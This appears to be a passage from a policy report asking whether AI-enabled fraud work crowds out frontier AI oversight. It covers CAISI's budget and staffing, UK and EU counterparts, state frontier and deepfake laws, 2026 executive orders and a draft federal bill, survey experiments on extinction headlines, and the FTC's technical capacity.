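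In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. Calls for more money grew after that summer's incidents at AI laboratories.

More money would not immediately produce more testers. The Institute for Progress assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. CAISI's $10 million would therefore pay for fewer than 30 of them, with nothing left for computing. To compete with industry for senior researchers, CAISI would have to pay more than the ordinary scale allows, which requires special hiring authority.

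AI companies probably compete for these researchers more than fraud units do, since fraud units mostly need investigators, accountants and lawyers. If so, even ending fraud would do little to help CAISI fill its posts. CAISI's and fraud units' needs may overlap more for cybersecurity specialists, who can test a model's ability to attack computer networks and investigate people who carry out such attacks.

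CAISI has had other troubles with no obvious connection to fraud. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). AP reported that by November other staff had left, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Anyone blaming fraud for a decline in CAISI's work in 2026 would have to separate its effect from that of these other troubles.

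### Staff in Britain and the European Union

AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. The Institute for Progress's budget estimate for a fully equipped CAISI is close to that, as expected, because it compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending.

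The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit. The others do work such as encouraging European companies to use AI, so the safety unit's size is a better estimate of how many people oversee frontier models. The office plans to add about 40 posts, which would nearly double the safety unit if they all went there. Hiring may be slow, because the European Commission recruits through formal selection procedures and generally considers only EU citizens, while many leading AI researchers are American, Canadian, British or Chinese.

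### Who shares what with fraud work

The table applies to six overseers the argument's second premise, that fraud and frontier AI oversight draw on a shared pool. Three of the six are agencies that already had other duties when a law or an order gave them part of the oversight work.

| Overseer | Shares staff with fraud work? | Shares a budget? | Shares leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No sign of it | Only in Congress, where one bill also funds the FBI | Only at the top of government |
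| US Treasury, under the order of 2 June 2026 | Unknown | Yes, at the level of the department | Yes, the Treasury Secretary |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Unknown | Yes, at the level of the department | Yes, the attorney general |
| New York's financial regulator, under the RAISE Act | Unknown, though AI has its own office | Depends on how the regulator charges developers | Yes, the superintendent |
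| UK AISI | Yes, through its criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Not with fraud investigators | Only at the level of the Commission | Partly, because the same department deals with scams on online platforms |

The premise holds most clearly at UK AISI. It also holds for the leaders of the Treasury and the two state agencies, who must divide their time between fraud and AI developers. It fails for CAISI's staff and mostly fails for the EU AI Office's, since neither body investigates fraud.

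### CAISI and the FBI in Congress

CAISI and the FBI compete for money only in the sense that all programs funded by the same spending bill do, including weather satellites and Mars missions. The Senate's 2027 bill divides $81.1 billion among the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA and several other agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing competing priorities with limited resources.

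The committee also set aside substantial extra money for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires and the Commerce Department has to carry out. For an office inside that department, the census is a more obvious competing demand for funds than fraud is.

Cutting CAISI to fund the FBI would be pointless because CAISI is so much smaller. The bill would give the FBI $11.5 billion for all its work, including financial fraud, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Closing CAISI and giving its $10 million to the FBI would increase the FBI's budget by less than 0.1 percent. Moving 0.1 percent of the FBI's budget to CAISI would more than double what Congress gives CAISI.

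The same bill provides additional money to investigate and prosecute fraud against federal programmes. This suggests that legislators respond to fraud when taxpayers are the victims, but it is not evidence that voice-cloning scams have diverted money from frontier testing.

Most decisions about CAISI's budget may not involve the FBI. The Institute for Progress notes that NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories and that its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 percent of it. They could raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million by moving about 9 percent of that discretionary money. Other NIST scientists would lose that funding, so they are CAISI's closest competitors for it.

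The institute points out that other federal agencies can buy evaluation work from CAISI, so CAISI could still end up doing fraud work. A consumer regulator, for example, might pay CAISI to test deepfake-detection software. The payment would help CAISI's budget, but the work would occupy the same few specialists, and CAISI could not quickly hire more.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns frontier models and AI crime to different departments. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that defends civilian computer networks, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses this measure to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, the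 three bodies had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

The order directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It does not name him as having a part in this testing.

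That leaves out much AI-enabled fraud, because someone who clones a voice to persuade a victim to send money doesn't break into a computer. Only 144 of the FBI's AI-related complaints in 2025 belonged to the five types it treats as cyber threats, such as ransomware and malware, while 4,356 were about investment scams. The true number of AI-assisted break-ins is probably much higher, because victims may not recognise them and some report directly to FBI field offices. Even so, prosecutors could follow the order and spend very little time on the scams that cost the public most.

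Fraud work and frontier AI oversight come closest together at the Treasury. The department already dealt with financial crime, and its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The order also gives it a role in designing the frontier scheme and 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The analysts who read banks' reports may never work with a frontier model, but the Treasury Secretary has limited time and is responsible for both kinds of work.

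The order makes all of this subject to the money Congress provides. The Senate's 2027 proposal would keep the Treasury's main cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, according to MeriTalk. Senators also want the Treasury to brief them on the risk that AI models will exploit unknown software flaws at financial institutions. More tasks with the same money would suggest that the budget limits what the Treasury can do, but the clearinghouse may draw on other accounts. The extra work also comes from cybersecurity, so if anything at the Treasury crowds out frontier testing, it is more likely to be defending banks from hackers than fighting scams.

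The division of labour set out in the order has already shifted. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AP later cited two former officials who said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

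Critics quoted by AP worry that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring more money. The move also makes CAISI depend on the attention of Kratsios and Cairncross, who are responsible for science and cybersecurity policy across the government. A serious attack on hospitals or banks could leave them little time for model tests. Neither runs a fraud agency, so a wave of ordinary scams would probably take up much less of their time.

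### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the attorney general's department also brings consumer-fraud cases. A surge in fraud could therefore make the department less likely to act on incident reports in court, though the reports would still arrive.

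Fraud cases might well take priority over a case under SB 53. The SEC studies found that busy offices avoided slow investigations, and a dispute over whether a developer followed its own safety plan would be slow and highly technical. The law also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Fraud cases can return much larger sums to voters, so a department that measured success by money recovered would have little reason to put its best lawyers on a case against an AI developer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

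However, the attorney general is elected, and a lawsuit against a famous AI company would attract far more publicity than another action against a telemarketer. Since SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, one or two lawyers with no other duties might be enough to monitor them between lawsuits.

New York divides the work differently. Its RAISE Act, as amended, creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, and the state's attorney general can sue developers. The department also supervises banks and insurers and investigates financial fraud, so an AI-enabled attack on New York's banks could create urgent work for it just when its AI office needed help from colleagues.

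Unlike most agencies, the department generally charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervising them. If developers pay for the AI office too, the department cannot easily spend that office's budget on fraud. But funding alone would not stop it from reassigning the office's staff, as the FBI's reserved account for health care fraud showed.

### UK AISI and the EU AI Office

In February 2025 the British government deliberately added crime to UK AISI's work. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The government named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes it was concerned about. The same institute therefore pays for both research on crime and tests of the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

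Crime is probably the smaller task at UK AISI, unlike in the earlier example of an office with 50 staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of the institute's technical staff worked on criminal misuse and 90 on everything else. If the government doubled the crime team without hiring anyone, the rest of the institute would lose 11 percent of its staff. That would hurt, but most of the testing would continue. Crime research would have to grow much more to have the same effect as a modest increase in the earlier example.

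The crime team may also not weaken frontier oversight. Its researchers study what AI models allow criminals to do, which is close to their colleagues' work, and their findings may improve the institute's other tests. The risk to oversight would be greater if ministers asked the institute to help with individual police investigations, because those involve victims and deadlines and teach the testers less about new models.

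The EU AI Office is further removed from fraud work, since investigating fraud is mainly a job for national police forces. But it belongs to the same Commission department as the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, and they have questioned large online platforms about financial scams. The AI Office has also worked on rules for labelling AI-generated content, which are partly meant to prevent deception. So a political panic about deepfakes could add to the office's work even if nobody asked it to investigate fraud. The 40 or so people in the safety unit would be affected only if managers moved them to other tasks or gave the new posts to other units.

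### Figures that agencies have not published

There appears to be no published breakdown of how any of these six overseers divides its staff's time between fraud and frontier AI. The British government has not said how large the criminal misuse team is relative to the rest of UK AISI, and no public information shows whether the Treasury hired new people for its clearinghouse or moved them from other work. CAISI has decided to stop publishing its research, so even its output is hard to follow.

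Most of this information would be easy to collect. In an afternoon, an office with a few dozen staff could compare its planned and actual work, the same comparison the Inspector General made for the FBI. In California, the comparison would require little more than the number of lawyers assigned to SB 53 and a list of their other cases.

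## Legislative records and survey experiments on political attention

If fraud uses up political attention, the effect might appear in the laws that legislators pass or in what voters worry about.

### Deepfake laws and frontier laws

Ballotpedia, a non-profit that follows American politics, has kept a public list of state bills on deepfakes since June 2024. Its staff find the bills with keyword searches, review them by hand and tag each with one or more topics. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 52 laws enacted by July 2024 and 64 by the same date in 2025. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, gives Ballotpedia's 2026 figure as 58 by July.

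Few states have enacted laws on frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) lists a similar bill that Illinois legislators had passed by July 2026. Connecticut had enacted only one of the provisions in these measures, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
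|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake laws enacted by July | 52 | 64 | 58 |
| Broad laws on frontier developers | 0 | 2 | 1 passed by legislators by July |

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports 67 deepfake laws for all of 2025, more than 30 for each frontier law. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on frontier or foundation models make up only 2.9 percent of the state AI bills tracked that year, so the small number of frontier laws isn't mainly due to bills dying for lack of time. Legislators may have been too busy to draft more, but a count of bills can't show that.

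Most of the deepfake laws have little to do with fraud. Of the 64 that Ballotpedia counted in 2025, 42 concerned sexually explicit images. At most 8 carried its tag for consumer protection, fraud and extortion, because that tag was not among the three most common and the third most common covered 8 laws. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, reported that 15 states passed laws in 2025 on deepfakes tied to financial fraud, but its figure also includes intellectual property theft and criminal harassment.

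These counts may also miss many laws on scams. A law that raised the penalty for impersonating a bank by telephone would not appear in a deepfake tracker unless it mentioned fake audio, even if most of the callers used cloned voices. Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, the Transparency Coalition counted 73 AI laws, MultiState 144 and Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University 159. The ratio of deepfake laws to frontier laws would be large under any of these definitions, but the ratio of fraud laws to frontier laws is unknown.

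If another AI topic is taking state legislators' time, it is more likely to be chatbots than fraud. Babwah Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in the first half of 2026, compared with two in 2025. Meanwhile, the number of deepfake laws fell slightly.

Federal pressure also affects which subjects the states choose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but named child safety and data centres among the subjects to be left to the states. States have since produced a great deal of legislation on both. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced this, although he notes that both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. A legislator who dropped a frontier AI bill in 2026 could have been avoiding a lawsuit, and a researcher who looked only at changes in the number of bills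 on each topic might wrongly conclude that scams had displaced it.

### The states that passed frontier laws

CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* counts the deepfake bills that legislators in each state have introduced since 2019, and all three states with frontier AI legislation are among the top five. This looks more like the opposite of simple crowding out, which predicts that the states busiest with deepfakes would do less about frontier AI.

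| State | Deepfake bills since 2019 | Broad frontier law by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 49 | Enacted in 2025 |
| California | 36 | Enacted in 2025 |
| New Jersey | 31 | None |
| Massachusetts | 23 | None |
| Illinois | 21 | Passed by legislators in 2026 |

The three states also enacted some of these bills. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* lists laws on sexual deepfakes in all three. New York has had a law on deepfakes in elections since April 2024, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, and California enacted two that September.

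If the three frontier laws were distributed among the 50 states at random, the chance that all three would be in the top five states for deepfake bills would be about 1 in 2,000. But the same features of a state could easily produce both a frontier law and many deepfake bills. California and New York have large legislatures that work for much of the year and introduce many bills on almost everything. New Jersey and Massachusetts have been very active on deepfakes without passing a frontier law, although Babwah Brennen reports that both were considering significant proposals on frontier models or chatbots.

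Political party predicts frontier laws better than deepfake activity does. The states that have passed frontier legislation all have Democratic governments. In the first half of 2025, however, states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers enacted 37 of the 64 deepfake laws Ballotpedia counted, while states under full Democratic control enacted 15. Texas legislators introduced or carried over 34 deepfake bills that year, as many as New York legislators did, but passed no frontier law comparable to New York's.

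CAID's figures are also rough. It lists only about two dozen enacted deepfake laws, but Ballotpedia had counted 174 by July 2025, so CAID's search or its record of what became law must miss many of them. Its ranking of states by bills introduced is probably more reliable than its totals, but Texas isn't among the top states.

The pattern is still evidence against any strong form of crowding out, because legislators in the states with the most deepfake bills evidently had time for frontier AI. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, in which California would have passed its frontier law a year earlier if deepfakes had never come up. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same states over time and find something that increased fraud in some of them without making their legislators more interested in AI.

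### How much time a law takes

Trackers count each law once, however much work it required. CAID calls bills on election deepfakes "low-friction" because legislators can agree that the harm is real without taking a position on AI regulation in general. Bills on sexual deepfakes follow a template that legislators already know. They identify a victim, define the harmful act, attach a penalty and refer to the existing criminal code.

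A frontier law has no such template. Its drafters must decide which models it covers, what developers must disclose and who checks those disclosures. Opposition from large companies can also take up time. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI opposed similar measures before endorsing the Illinois bill, which would require outside audits from 2028.

If a deepfake bill took 3 hours of committee time and a frontier bill took 60 (both invented numbers), the 64 deepfake laws of early 2025 would have taken 192 hours and the two frontier laws 120. The ratio would be 32 to 1 in laws but 1.6 to 1 in hours. The deepfake hours would also have been spread across many states. A legislature that passed four deepfake bills would have spent 12 hours on them, too little to prevent it from considering a frontier bill. Most state legislatures keep records of hearings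 and floor debates, which would allow a proper comparison.

A short bill can still take up government resources after it passes. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* traces the litigation over California's two laws on election deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 17 September 2024, and an opponent sued the same day. A federal judge blocked most of one law 15 days later. In August 2025 he permanently barred the state from enforcing that law, and from enforcing the other against two online platforms. The state appealed on 19 September 2025. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) dates SB 53, California's frontier AI law, to 29 September, ten days later.

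The attorney general's department had to defend the deepfake laws and now has to enforce SB 53. If the deepfake laws have reduced frontier oversight in California, they are more likely to have done so in that department than in the legislature. The effect would also come from disputes over election satire, the subject of the first lawsuit, and have little to do with scams.

### The federal fraud order

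President Trump's main order on fraud is Executive Order 14390 of 6 March 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), covers phishing, impersonation, financial fraud and sexual extortion, and never mentions AI. The order's main tasks had these deadlines:

| Task | Who had to do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Review existing methods against foreign criminal groups | State, Treasury, War, Justice and Homeland Security | 5 May 2026 |
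| Recommend a programme to return seized money to victims | Attorney General | 4 June 2026 |
| Send the President a plan to dismantle scam centres | The same five departments | 4 July 2026 |

The plan had to include a new team to coordinate federal work against these groups, inside a centre Trump had set up under a 2025 immigration order. The Attorney General also had to keep prioritising online fraud. The order requiring the plan came with no money of its own, so its measures depend on what Congress has provided.

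It was part of a wider campaign. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a second fraud order that month and a new Justice Department division for fraud. The White House had announced the division in January, and the Treasury Secretary announced related measures the next day.

Trump signed the June order on frontier models less than three months after the fraud order, which suggests that the government's attention is not strictly zero-sum. If it were, a campaign of this size should have pushed frontier AI aside. A single case is weak evidence, and he might have acted sooner or more forcefully without the fraud campaign. He may also have had separate reasons for acting on frontier models, which would hide any effect of the fraud work.

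The two orders placed demands on some of the same people. The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to design the frontier scheme, so for about a month the Treasury had to work on both that scheme and the plan against scam centres. The fraud order also required CISA to help states resist cybercrime. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which was helping to write the scam-centre plan. Comparing who worked on each task in June 2026 would be one of the best available tests of crowding out, because two presidential deadlines created the overlap and the work was short enough to trace.

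### The Great American AI Act

On the day Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a discussion draft of a bill that covers both fraud and frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of such models would have to hire an independent auditor at least twice a year if their revenue is above $500 million. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports.

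The same part of the draft increases the penalties for AI-assisted fraud. The maximum would be a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison for mail or wire fraud, and $2 million and 30 years for bank fraud. Obernolte and Trahan wrote about 70 pages on CAISI, developers, auditors and whistleblowers, but only nine lines to amend the law on mail fraud. Page counts are a crude measure of legislators' effort, but these fit the idea that a fraud provision takes far less time than one on frontier AI.

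The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also includes fraud. It covers a model that steals by false pretences with no meaningful human oversight, if there is a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in losses. Frontier oversight would therefore cover a model that ran scams by itself on a large enough scale. The $1 billion threshold exceeds the total losses in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025, including those where people ran the scam.

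The draft could make work on deepfakes and oversight of frontier AI draw on the same resources at CAISI, which they don't seem to do now. It would require the centre to develop tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, which would help investigators and platforms deal with deepfakes, and would also make it responsible for the auditors. If Congress passed the bill without enough funding, CAISI's director would have to choose between these tasks, and a deepfake scandal could then directly affect frontier oversight.

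The draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would leave alone their laws on how people use AI. Most deepfake laws would survive, but at least some of the duties in the California and New York frontier laws probably would not. State legislators would then spend more of their time on fraud because Congress had stopped them from regulating frontier development, not because they were overloaded. State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could choose to receive audit reports and could sue under the federal law. The limit on state laws and the main transparency duties for developers would expire after three years.

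An earlier federal attempt to limit state AI laws also treated fraud and frontier AI differently. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. A proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted general laws on deceptive practices, child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Legislators who wanted to restrict the states were apparently more willing to let them regulate fraud than frontier models. Fraud laws are popular and rarely threaten a developer's plans, so this preference may have had nothing to do with the number of scams.

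### The dispute over distraction

The public debate about limited attention has mostly been over whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that it does, and called on people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial and quotes a *Washington Post* article from the following week, in which critics of the extinction argument complained that it focuses on "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Some critics add that focusing on distant dangers suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products already do.

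These critics fear that concern about frontier risks will displace concern about harms such as fraud, whereas the crowding-out argument is that the reverse will happen. Both views depend on attention being scarce, and both could be right at different times or about different people. For example, a newspaper editor might prefer a dramatic story about extinction while a police minister cares only about scams.

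*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the opposite view, arguing that concern about one problem with AI usually adds to concern about others. It says that claims that one concern distracts from another are usually false, though it accepts that this sometimes happens. Concern could spread this way because a person who has heard a convincing fake of a relative's voice finds it easier to believe that AI could do something worse.

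### An experiment on extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

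Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

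The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
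| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously, and most of the estimates for immediate harm also went up. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about capability on a ten-point scale. The estimates were +0.31 for existential harm and +0.14 for immediate harm, and neither was significant after the correction.

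The correction matters because the three experiments tested 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The June estimate was slightly positive. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Half the participants in May were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement from each category, while those in June rated every statement.

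People in every group were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms and more likely to cause them, but they expected the two kinds of harm to be about equally serious. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or".

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not greatly reduce concern about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about whether fraud reduces concern about frontier AI, which is the reverse effect. Immediate harms may be more vivid and personal, and so may displace an abstract worry more easily than the abstract worry displaces them. People's concern about immediate harms was also already fairly high, which may make it harder to shift.

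The experiment collected most of the data needed to test whether reading about immediate risks affects concern about existential risk. One group read only about immediate risks, so its ratings of existential risk could be compared with the control group's. The May experiment also asked about support for AI governance. The article's main text doesn't report these effects, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate them. The result would still be only indirect evidence about fraud, because the immediate risks in the article are mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Unlike worries about biased hiring software, which are about the companies that make AI, worries about scams may be about criminals.

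### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists call the idea that people can worry about only so much the "finite pool of worry". It resembles Zhu's zero-sum theory of public attention, but concerns how people feel about problems more than which ones they name first. If this idea is right, a person who becomes more afraid of scams must become less afraid of something else.

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a version of the idea in which people have a small, separate capacity for worry about AI. If they did, the rise in concern about existential risk should have reduced concern about immediate risks by a similar amount, and it didn't.

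Their results are weaker evidence against a larger pool that includes everything a person worries about. Suppose the headlines raised concern about existential risk by 0.28 points, and the increase came equally from ten other worries, such as rent and illness. Each would fall by 0.028 points. The margin of error for immediate harms in June was about 0.1 points on the same scale, so the experiment could not have detected a fall that small.

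The rating scales are also a problem, because a participant can give every danger a 9, while legislators don't have time to give every bill a full day of debate. Reading about a scam might make voters more worried about both scams and frontier models, but their representatives might still have time to act on only one. Crowding out can therefore happen in politics even if people don't have a finite pool of worry, though a finite pool would make it more likely.

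A better experiment would make people choose how to divide a fixed sum among policing fraud, testing frontier models and other public services. Beforehand, one group could read about a voice-cloning scam as a crime story, a second could read about the same scam as a story about AI companies, and a third could read about something unrelated. If attention to scams crowds out attention to frontier AI, the first two groups should give less to model testing than the third. But Zhu found that news about one issue could increase concern about another when reporters connected the two, so the story about AI companies might have the opposite effect.

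The number of people needed is large but affordable. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the rule of thumb is:

people in each group = 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the difference measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individual answers vary. For a fairly small effect of 0.1, each group needs 1,600 people, so the three groups need 4,800. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many for their June experiment.

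### Using present harms to win support

Some advocates of stronger AI rules think they should talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, the difficulty of imagining exponential growth, and the lack of connection to people's own lives. They say concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages to check this.

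If they are right, a wave of scams could help frontier oversight by making AI feel like a personal problem. But they have an interest in the answer, since they want more public engagement with AI. They also don't emphasise fraud, which may affect people's views differently from other harms because victims have a criminal to blame. Greater concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean more support for testing frontier models, either. Someone frightened by a cloned voice might want longer prison sentences and have no opinion about audits.

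Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion about extinction differs slightly from Hoes and Gilardi's, but the two are compatible. In the experiments, extinction headlines raised concern about extinction, at least during the survey. However, this was a small change in a rating given a few minutes later, which is very different from joining a campaign.

State legislation offers some evidence about how lawmakers respond to concrete harms. Concern about children's use of chatbots has so far produced mostly chatbot laws, which require warnings that the user is talking to a machine and safeguards against self-harm. This suggests that legislators may address only the immediate problem. But Babwah Brennen describes a Californian bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them, which is close to what frontier laws require of developers. CAID reports bills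 in New York and Maryland that would make AI developers mark the content their systems produce, so that duties would no longer fall only on people who misuse AI. Both proposals respond to harm to users or victims by placing duties on the companies that build AI, though neither requires tests for a model's most dangerous capabilities.

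## Case histories: what fraud enforcement adds in skills and legal precedent

A government that has spent five years fighting AI-enabled fraud might employ engineers who can tell when a company's technical answers are evasive, and lawyers who have made reluctant technology companies hand over internal records and won orders forcing companies to stop selling products or delete them. If a frontier developer then concealed a dangerous test result, this government could start investigating the next day. A government that had ignored fraud would first have to hire the staff and work out its powers. Frontier cases may be rare and urgent, so experience from more common cases could be very valuable.

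Skills and legal precedent should be assessed separately, because an agency can employ excellent engineers but have no legal power over a developer, or win a sweeping order but have nobody who can check whether the developer obeys it. The FTC has the longest record on both, having hired technologists and brought cases against companies that make, sell or use AI.

### The FTC's technologists

The FTC has been adding technical staff to its work on deception for most of a century. According to the FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), staff began reviewing radio advertisements in 1934. In 1940 the agency set up a medical division to advise on claims about food, drugs and cosmetics, and by 1953 that division's successor was responsible for testing product samples. The Internet Lab, which opened in 1999, gave investigators computers for finding online fraud and saving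 websites as court evidence. It later grew into a general laboratory for consumer-protection cases.

Testing samples is the closest parallel in this history to testing AI models. An agency that started with misleading advertisements came to employ scientists to examine the advertised products, but they worked on cases about advertisers' claims. When Congress required companies in 1938 to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, it made the Food and Drug Administration responsible for enforcing the rule. AI oversight could develop in the same way, with a fraud agency that knows how to examine a model but has no power to keep it off the market.

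The FTC's mobile phone unit is a clearer example of how skills spread. The agency created it in 2010 and within a couple of years had broadened its work to all technology. Its later research included discrimination in Facebook advertising and the viewing data that smart TV makers collect. This is good evidence that technical skill can move from one product to another, at least inside one agency that applies the same laws to both.

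In February 2023 the FTC voted to create an Office of Technology. Its first head, Stephanie Nguyen, said in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that technology was changing too fast for a case-by-case approach. The office's staff come from software engineering, design, research and product management. They help lawyers decide what to ask a company, interpret the documents it hands over, and design remedies.

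The office's report includes sample questions for an investigation of an imaginary online platform. Investigators might ask how the platform shares data among its businesses, what goes into its pricing algorithms, and where it keeps its encryption keys. Someone who could ask such questions and recognise a bad answer could learn a lot about how well an AI developer protects its models from theft, but the answers would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

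Only some of this skill came from fraud work, and much of the knowledge most relevant to frontier AI came from the FTC's work on competition. The office also serves the agency's competition lawyers, and its report discusses surveillance and concentrated markets at least as much as scams. The FTC's list of its technology work from June 2021 to January 2025 includes a contest for ways to protect people from cloned voices and a change to the telemarketing rules to cover AI robocalls, but also research on cloud computing, partnerships between AI companies, and "open-weights" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

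*From Principles to Rules* discusses nine safety practices for frontier developers, which give a rough way to judge how much of the FTC's experience would be useful.

| Practice for frontier developers | Related work at the FTC |
|---|---|
| Securing the model's weights (its trained parameters) and other systems | Orders and guidance on data security |
| Giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities | Guidance on fixing known software flaws |
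| Making AI-generated material identifiable | Contest on voice cloning |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Cases and rules on AI-assisted deception |
| Controlling and auditing training data | Orders to delete data and models |
| Reporting information about models | Demands for information from AI companies |
| Evaluating models and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses) | Little that is comparable |
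| Deciding in advance what safeguards a more capable model needs | Little that is comparable |
| Giving priority to research on AI risks | Little that is comparable |

Some of these matches are loose, but fraud enforcement and frontier AI oversight overlap more than you would expect from comparing voice-cloning scams with biological weapons. The biggest gap is in model evaluation, which also makes frontier oversight unusual.

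*From Principles to Rules* assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, experience assessing companies' security programmes would be useful to a frontier AI regulator from the start. But the chapter also assumes that regulators have limited expertise in frontier AI and calls on governments to build it urgently, so it does not support the idea that existing agencies already have enough.

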